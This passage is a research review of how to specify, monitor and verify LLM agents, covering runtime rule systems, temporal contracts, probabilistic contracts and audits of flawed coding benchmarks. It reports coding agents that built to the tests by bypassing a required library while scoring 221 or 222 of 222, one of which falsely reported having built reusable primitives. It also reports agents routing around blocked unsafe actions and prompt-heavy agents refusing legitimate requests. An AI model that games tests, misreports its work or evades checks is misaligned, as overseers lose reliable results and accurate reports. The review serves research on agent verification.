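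The benchmark ran 38 model variants on 33 tasks of this kind. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, scores rose from 0% for the smallest model to 70.7% for the largest. But newer models weren't consistently better. One series of GPT versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. So a developer who upgrades the model can't assume the agent will still meet conditions it met before, which is a good reason to have a program check them.

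### Rules on single actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that a program checks while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. Their example is a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Enforce: pause and ask the user to confirm.

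The transfer goes ahead if Bob is the user's son, but the user can stop it if the agent has picked a new colleague with the same name. Other rules can end the run, substitute a predefined action or make the model re-evaluate its plan.

When a rule like this blocks an action, it identifies the action and the agent that proposed it, but the fault may have started earlier. For example, an out-of-date list of family members would make the rule block a legitimate transfer. A rule against buying any ticket that costs more than $600 with taxes would have prevented the $640 purchase, but it would not have shown which component should have added the taxes.

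AgentSpec's main result is that its rules stop more than 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent. When instructed to do risky things, such as copying sensitive files, the agent tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

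In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, including some that the agent had completed more than half the time without them. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also made a self-driving system comply with the law in every scenario tested.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results provide little evidence about dangers nobody anticipated. In a fairer test, OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the coding and household cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases and 71% of the household hazards. o1 wrote the driving rules without seeing any cases, and they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

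### Rules about order

Many company policies depend on what happened earlier in a run. Temporal logic can express these with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a refund that needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. One way to write the policy is:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

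The first half of the formula requires an approval and forbids any refund before it. The second half limits the size of every refund. The ContrAgent system turns such formulas into small state machines that check each proposed tool call before it runs. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the call violates the second half, and ContrAgent blocks it.

A rule can also require something to happen later. For example, G(refund → F confirmation) requires every refund to be followed eventually by a confirmation message. No single action breaks this rule, because the agent could still send the message, so ContrAgent reports a failure only after the session ends. Checking the rule can therefore show that the message is missing, but it can't identify one step at which the agent should have sent it.

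ContrAgent's contracts use the same IDLE, ACTIVE and FAIL values as the contracts for machines in the first section. They locate faults better than a plain rule does because each contract separates the agent's duties from assumptions about everything else. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to stay within them. If the service authorises $42 and the agent proposes $50, the agent is at fault. If the service supplies an invalid authorisation, the assumption fails and the investigation moves to the service. However, the contract treats the agent as one component, so it can't distinguish a bad prompt from a bad model.

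Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed.

| How the procedure was applied | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
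| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| Written in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many legitimate requests, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, compared with at least 77% at every procedure length with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's safety advantage was larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for which the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

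SOPBench is a favourable test of this approach because its procedures already have a logical structure that a program can convert into formulas, whereas most companies have only prose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review, which should catch some of these errors.

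Blocking bad actions also doesn't guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on tau-bench in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. ContrAgent may have done better partly because its rejections can include the required next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. The two systems were also tested on different tasks, and the finding about blocked agents comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest rating for certainty.

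Some errors never appear in a tool call. When ContrAgent replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in an agent's data, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call, and some of those only changed what the agent wrote to the user. Its rules for tau2-bench cover only the 37 policy requirements that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of calls. They leave out any requirement that depends on facts in the database.

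Another system, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), applies temporal rules as the model generates its output. The rules can refer only to tool outputs from earlier steps, so a rule could forbid a purchase until a tool has returned a total fare, but it couldn't depend on the result of the purchase itself. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that agents under this system followed their temporal rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks.

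### Contracts between agents

Contracts for several agents allow a developer to find some faults before anything runs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, list four conditions for passing work safely from agent A to agent B:

1. A's output has a type that B accepts.
2. A's guarantee, together with any condition on the handover, implies everything B assumes.
3. A may not do anything that B's policies prohibit.
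4. If A breaks a rule and recovers, its output still meets B's assumptions.

In the ticket example, suppose the fare finder guarantees a base fare and the booking agent assumes a total price. Both are numbers, so the first condition holds. The second fails because a base fare isn't necessarily a total price. A developer who compared the two contracts would discover the missing taxes before the booking agent bought a ticket. The developers would then have to decide which agent should change, and afterwards they could use the contracts to identify any agent that departed from that decision.

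In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract between agents accepts a class of outcomes rather than a single answer. These can include a valid solution, a justified refusal to answer or a handover to a person. For example, an agent that can't find a fare under $600 could satisfy its contract by reporting that there isn't one.

Several frameworks apply these ideas to teams of agents, but they have had little testing so far. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes contracts on single steps and on whole traces, so that a program can report the first step that breaks one. For example, a contract might require a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. The paper defines the method and its measures but reports no empirical study. The first violation also may not be the cause of the failure,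 as in some of the runs that AgentRx examined.

Augé, Grassi and colleagues at Cisco built a system (*MAS-Lab*, 2026) in which developers declare every agent, tool and permitted handover in a text file. Their example is a trip planner in which a moderator delegates to agents for schedules, routes and fares. A separate file can add limits, such as a maximum of $0.50 for the fare agent's model calls. The runtime blocks any undeclared tool or handover and records the decision, so a developer can see that a database query is missing because a rule stopped it.

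The test of these controls was very small. On six ordinary queries, none of the controls intervened and the agents behaved exactly as before. When the researchers planted a forbidden destination in another query, a filter blocked the route agent's database call and left the other three agents unaffected. This shows that the controls work as designed in a simple case, but not how many real faults a team would find by writing such a file.

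### Contracts that hold most of the time

A language model may occasionally break a requirement, however carefully a developer words it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore divides requirements into hard ones, which an agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers. The paper defines an acceptable agent using a probability *p*, a tolerance δ and a recovery window *k*.

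Suppose an agent has ten soft requirements, with *p* = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3. In at least 95% of sessions, it must keep every hard requirement throughout. It may break one soft requirement at a time, but if it breaks two or more at once, it must get back to at most one within three steps. It must also meet this soft-requirement condition in at least 95% of sessions.

Bhardwaj tested such contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard requirements was 88–100%, and the recovery rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the model. The contracts also detected five to seven soft violations per session that went unnoticed in agents without contracts, but this difference is unsurprising because those agents had no means of detecting them.

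Developers often want to know how reliable a chain of such components will be. If component *i* keeps its contract in a fraction *p*ᵢ of runs, it breaks it in 1 − *p*ᵢ. The chance that at least one component breaks its contract can't exceed the sum of these fractions. For *m* components, this gives:

P(all contracts hold) ≥ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)

If ten components each break their contracts in at most 1% of runs, the chance that any of them does so in a given run is at most 10%. All ten therefore meet their contracts in at least 90% of runs, however their failures are related. That minimum rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, if the failures are independent, and to 99% if they always happen together.

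The bound quickly becomes useless as components get less reliable. For ten components at 90% each, it guarantees only that their joint reliability is at least zero. The bound also depends on whether the failure rate is per call or per run. If the 1% applies to each call and each of the ten components makes ten calls per run, the upper limit on the chance of a violation rises from 10% to 100%.

Correlated failures do more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Each agent kept its contract about 61% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 15% of tasks. The measured overlap implies that both failed in about 37%. Using a different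 model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, but using one from a different company did not clearly weaken it further.

A chain of components can satisfy every contract and still give the user the wrong result. Suppose the fare finder must return total prices for the date it receives, and the booking agent must buy the cheapest fare under $600. If the planner passes on the wrong date and its contract requires only a valid date, all three components satisfy their contracts, but the user gets a ticket for the wrong day. The bound covers only the written contracts, so someone must show separately that satisfying all of them achieves the user's goal.

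A component can also satisfy its contract because the contract's assumption was false, as the booking component did when it bought the $640 ticket. The 1% has to come from representative runs, and Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they measured.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a stricter structure in which each of three layers guarantees what the next assumes. For a care robot, the first layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions, the second that conditions in the building allow it, and the third that the robot moves safely. The chance that all three succeed is the product of each layer's chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeeded. They do not test the proposal in an experiment, and they list teams of agents and changing conditions among the problems still to solve.

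### Proofs for code and tool calls

When an agent writes a program, a developer can require a proof that the program meets a formal statement. For a sorting program, the statement might require the output to be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The proof covers every input, including those that no test has tried. Stoica and colleagues describe this process in Coq, calling the formal statement the "statement specification" and the proof the "solution specification".

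If a program has an accepted proof and the system still gives the wrong result, the developer can look for the fault in the formal statement, the inputs or the other components. A missing proof is harder to interpret, because the program may be wrong or the agent may have failed to prove a correct program. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, recommends tools that return a short counterexample. If the sorting program turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, the developer can see that it drops duplicates.

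Bensalem and colleagues report that a system called VeriGuard reduced the success of attacks on agents to nearly zero. VeriGuard has a language model write the code that enforces a policy, formally verifies that code before use, and then monitors the agent as it runs.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the idea to the agent's actions. The agent must supply a proof with each tool call, and a gatekeeper allows the call only if the contract will still hold. A theorem guarantees that the agent complies from the time the contract starts until it closes, whatever calls and proofs it submits. The guarantee depends on accurate models of what the tools do. Because the proof must cover every state that the gatekeeper treats as possible, the gatekeeper may refuse a call that would have been harmless.

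### Asking before starting

None of these methods can supply a preference that the user never stated, so the agent has to ask for it. Missing information of this kind caused many of the tau-bench failures that Barke and colleagues studied.

Stoica and colleagues suggest two ways to handle a request like the one about travelling from Venice to Paris. The agent can ask which cities and what form of transport the user means, or it can answer and state its assumptions so that the user can correct them. Stating assumptions saves the user a question and works well when the user wants to know a travel time. It is much riskier when the agent is making a purchase, because the user may read the assumptions only after the agent has spent the money.

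This suggests that an agent should ask the customer when several products match a request and the next action is hard to undo. If four black lamps match and the agent has no other information, a guess will be right about a quarter of the time, while a question takes the customer a few seconds to answer. A developer could write this as an AgentSpec rule that runs before a purchase and checks whether more than one product matches.

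The developer also has to let the agent stop and ask questions, because under a contract that accepts only a completed order, a sensible question counts as a failure. But an agent that asks about every detail, such as which of two identical boxes to ship, gives back much of the work the user wanted to delegate.

### How much freedom should an agent keep?

Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for software developers, wants coding agents to have as little freedom as possible. He argues that when a model can do part of a job badly, nobody can trust it to do that part well. He therefore recommends that developers check every aspect they care about with an "executable oracle", a program that tests the work automatically. He calls the goal "zero degrees of freedom" and accepts that it is an aspiration.

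One of Regehr's examples is a C compiler written by Claude. It passed a large suite of tests but still had 34 serious bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. Regehr thinks that two existing tools, which generate endless test programs, would have prevented those bugs if the developers had used them during the process. The compiler also produced slow code. He suspects that a simple count of executed instructions would have led Claude to improve it, but he admits that this is speculation.

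Regehr has better evidence from his own work on routines that help a compiler predict a program's values. OpenAI's Codex wrote fairly good routines by itself. It produced the best results he had seen when it could use two tools, one that checked whether a routine was always correct and another that measured how precise it was. A useless routine could easily have satisfied either check alone, but was unlikely to satisfy both.

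The opposing view is that much of a language model's value comes from accepting work that nobody has fully specified. Stoica and colleagues favour clearer specifications, but they also call ambiguity one of the main strengths of language models. A person who asks for poster ideas may not know what they want until they see some. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed supports this view.

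The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Regehr is mainly concerned with software that has to work. He also lists qualities for which he knows no good automatic check, including sound architecture, a lack of needless complexity and a polished interface. The developer of JustHTML, a program that reads web pages, had a large test suite, but the coding agent still produced a poor architecture, and the developer had to guide it through the repairs by hand. Regehr concluded in March 2026 that code from the models of the time was generally unsuitable where these unmeasured qualities mattered.

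A developer can also set limits and leave the method to the agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) takes this idea from economics, where an incomplete contract can specify the criteria for success separately from the way to achieve it. An agent receives a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold, and the system stops the agent if it exceeds the budget. A program can easily check whether an agent asked for poster ideas has spent more than $5, but someone with good judgment about posters still has to decide whether the ideas meet the quality threshold.

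## What if the specification is wrong or incomplete?

Contracts and tests help an engineer find a fault only if they require the right thing. Suppose a developer copies the fare finder's contract from an older product. The contract requires base fares, but the rest of the new system expects full prices. The finder correctly returns $640 with taxes included. A checker reports that the finder has broken its contract, and an engineer tries to fix a component that was already working.

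Benchmarks give some idea of how common such mistakes are, because every task comes with an explicit check and outsiders can often inspect it.

### Checks that reject correct work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, sets two conditions for a rigorous test of an agent. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, outcome validity requires the grader to be both sound and complete.

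SWE-bench Verified fell well short of that condition, even though three engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change is right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 problems that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never requested.

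One of the 49 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user wants the diagrams to show each value's declared type. The tests start by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote as part of the fix but the description doesn't mention. A solution that draws the right diagram but gives its function a different name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

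An investigator who trusted this result would search for a faulty step in a run that had none. Replaying the run with the function renamed would even seem to confirm a false diagnosis, because the run would then succeed.

A model can pass such a test if it has learned the hidden requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly when it was added to the real software.

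OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and software engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken. Leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% were broken, some of those passes must have been on broken tasks, because passing every sound task would give a score of only about 70%.

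Defects like these also occur outside coding. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major defect, such as a wrong answer key or contradictory instructions, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in maths, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% in safety and alignment. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were fully right and 91% were at least partly right, so the 25.7% may be somewhat high, though it also leaves out any defects the model missed.

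Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10% and changed the ranking of models. Some of that gain could come from removing tasks that were merely hard, but the result suggests that some apparent agent failures were grading errors.

### When agents build for the tests

A check can also test only fair things and still lead an agent away from the task. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study released in June, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table. The original used React, a toolkit for web pages, and the new version had to be a library in another toolkit, Angular, that other products could use. The written task required "standalone, reusable building blocks". The original table was the specification of behaviour, so an agent could run it to see exactly what the new one should do.

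The researchers had 222 automated tests of that behaviour. A table can be tested only when it appears on a page, so the tests ran against a demo page that was supposed to get its table from the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. In half of those 12 runs, the agents were also warned to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

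| Access to tests | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

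Eleven of the 12 runs with access scored 221 or 222. The other run scored 161, and its agent never used the tests. But in seven of the 12, the demo page didn't rely on the library for at least one of selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. The agent had put the working code for that feature directly into the page, where no other product could reuse it. The library either lacked the feature or contained a version that the page never called.

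Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library functions with ones that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the table still passed all 29 resizing tests after this change. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent wrote in its closing report that it had built "standalone table primitives".

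The original table passes all 222 tests, so none of them requires incorrect behaviour. However, a page that only imitates a library can also pass them. The statement specification required a library, but the solution specification covered only the table's behaviour.

The tests did help with what they measured, since the libraries built without them lacked 33 to 74 of the behaviours. Claude's runs with the warning also show that an agent can pass every test and still route all four features through the library. But agents with access to the tests tended to leave out work that no test covered. All three Claude runs without access included a file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 test files that the agent wrote itself, while none of its six runs with access included either.

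Eighteen runs on one task can show that this happens, but not how often. Newer models have also replaced both of the models tested. The two sets of instructions differed in more than the warning, so the warning may not be why Claude's first three runs stayed on track.

### Tests that protect a bug

Since people find it hard to write good checks, developers might have a model write them. But a model that is given only the program may write tests for what the program does, whether or not that behavior is correct.

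Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this on 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects. They planted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch, then asked a model to write tests for the faulty code without showing it the correct version. They ran each test on both versions. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both.

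A test that passes only on faulty code preserves the mistake, as a saved run can, but the test looks more like a deliberate requirement. For example, if a test expects a fare of $560 because the code wrongly leaves out taxes, it fails when somebody adds them, and the correction can look like a new bug.

Many test-writing tools make the problem worse because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would discard the tests that revealed a fault. The experiment assumes that developers accept the model's tests without reading them, and a careful reviewer would reject some of the bad ones. But a reviewer who doesn't know whether fares should include taxes has no reason to object to $560.

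Working from a written specification should help, but an agent can misread it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that the agent's program and its tests may then contain the same mistake, so the tests pass. They compared tests written by the agents that had built three services with tests written by a separate verifier, which started from the specification before seeing any code. The verifier's tests detected more of the 46 planted faults (*p* = 0.006). Using a model from another company as the verifier didn't improve detection further.

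The agents' programs in that study were correct, so it doesn't show how often a shared misreading occurs. It did find that agents left some behaviour untested. The verifier also reported ambiguities in the specification and occasionally wrote a test that would pass only if the program gave the wrong result. Formal logic doesn't remove this last risk, because models often mistranslated requirements in the review by Dantas and colleagues.

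### Can models notice what is missing?

A verifier that starts from the specification will probably not test for a requirement that the specification omits, so somebody has to notice the gap first. Hamblin, Song and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *SLR-Eval* (2026). They collected 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and Python. Maintainers had discussed each proposal in public, and the researchers turned the problems raised and changes agreed on in those discussions into 1,726 criteria. An agent received a proposal's first draft, the project's code and earlier proposals, and had to find the problems and suggest revisions.

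One draft concerned Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. Some jobs make progress only when all of their parts run at once. If two such jobs each need four processors and the cluster has only four, the scheduler may give two to each, and both jobs get stuck. The draft was meant to prevent this, but its scheduler still assigned parts one at a time and held their processors while it waited for more, so two jobs could still block each other. The draft also didn't specify whether one group of parts could start if another group in the same application couldn't.

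Omissions made up 58% of the problems that reviewers had raised, and agents were worst at finding them. On average, the 23 agents met 22.8% of the criteria for omissions. An agent can check a sentence in the draft against the code, but to find an omission it has to work out what the draft should have included. The agents also used far more of their tool calls to inspect code than to consult earlier proposals, where maintainers often record the reasons for a design.

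Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. Even when agents correctly identified a problem, they met only 47% of the criteria for repairing it.

These scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat. The 22.8% is an average that includes small models and low-effort settings. To score 1, an agent would have to match the combined judgement of a discussion with 15 reviewers on average, which one expert working alone would be unlikely to do. Agents also got no credit for valid criticisms that no reviewer had made. Still, a missing rule about taxes is an omission, the kind of problem the agents did worst on, and developers who ask a model to complete their specifications are relying on it to find omissions.

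### Finding and correcting a written mistake

A defender of specifications can reply that people can find, dispute and correct a written mistake, but not an unstated expectation.

Recent audits partly support this reply. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the instructions, reference solution, grader and software environment of each task in a benchmark. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Several rounds of review, including checks by nine subject experts, had missed them. One task asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which encode the structure of a molecule as text, but its grader searches the list for names such as "Foscarnet". Anyone who reads the instructions and grader side by side can see the conflict. Auditing 50 tasks from another benchmark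 with five models cost less than $15.

People act on such findings. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes to 22 of its tasks, and the auditing program built by Wang and colleagues independently found 14 of the 21 main defects those fixes addressed. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro disagreed about dozens of tasks, but the reviewers could at least point to a specific test and description.

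Correction can take a long time, though. OpenAI published the defects in SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, and every one of those problems had passed a review by three engineers. Reviewers also tend to look where something has failed. A developer who sees a score of 222 out of 222 has little reason to open the demo page's code. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, a method that helps find overly strict tests but is likely to miss lenient ones. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the two reviews differed most on lenient tests. Engineers identified them as the most common issue in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the supervised agents.

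Writing a mistake down can even make it harder to remove. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that enforced a fault through several later changes to each project and found that 83–91% of these tests still enforced it at the end. Anyone who fixes such a fault will see the test fail and must decide whether the fix or the test is wrong. The disagreement is in the open, as claimed in the reply, but only someone who knows what the program should do can settle it.

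The other half of the reply is too strong, because people do discover unstated expectations when they judge outputs, as Epoch's staff and the participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues did. But if two people have different expectations, they have to put them into words to resolve the difference, and in doing so they begin to write a specification.

They then have to validate the specification itself, by checking that it matches what they want. In *Specification Engineering*, their report on a September 2025 research seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how to do this. Participants noted that the field has no shared definition of a good specification. Validation can also be a large part of the work. In one formal model of network architecture presented at the seminar, 62% of the code existed only to validate the model.

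One working group at the seminar wanted language models to propose and explain specifications, but strongly rejected using them for verification. The benchmark audits suggest a larger role, since models found real defects that experts had missed. But people confirmed the important findings in those audits, and the models mostly looked for conflicts between existing documents. If the fare finder's contract, tests and reference answers all leave out taxes, they don't conflict, and the first sign of the mistake may be a $640 charge to a customer who set a $600 limit.
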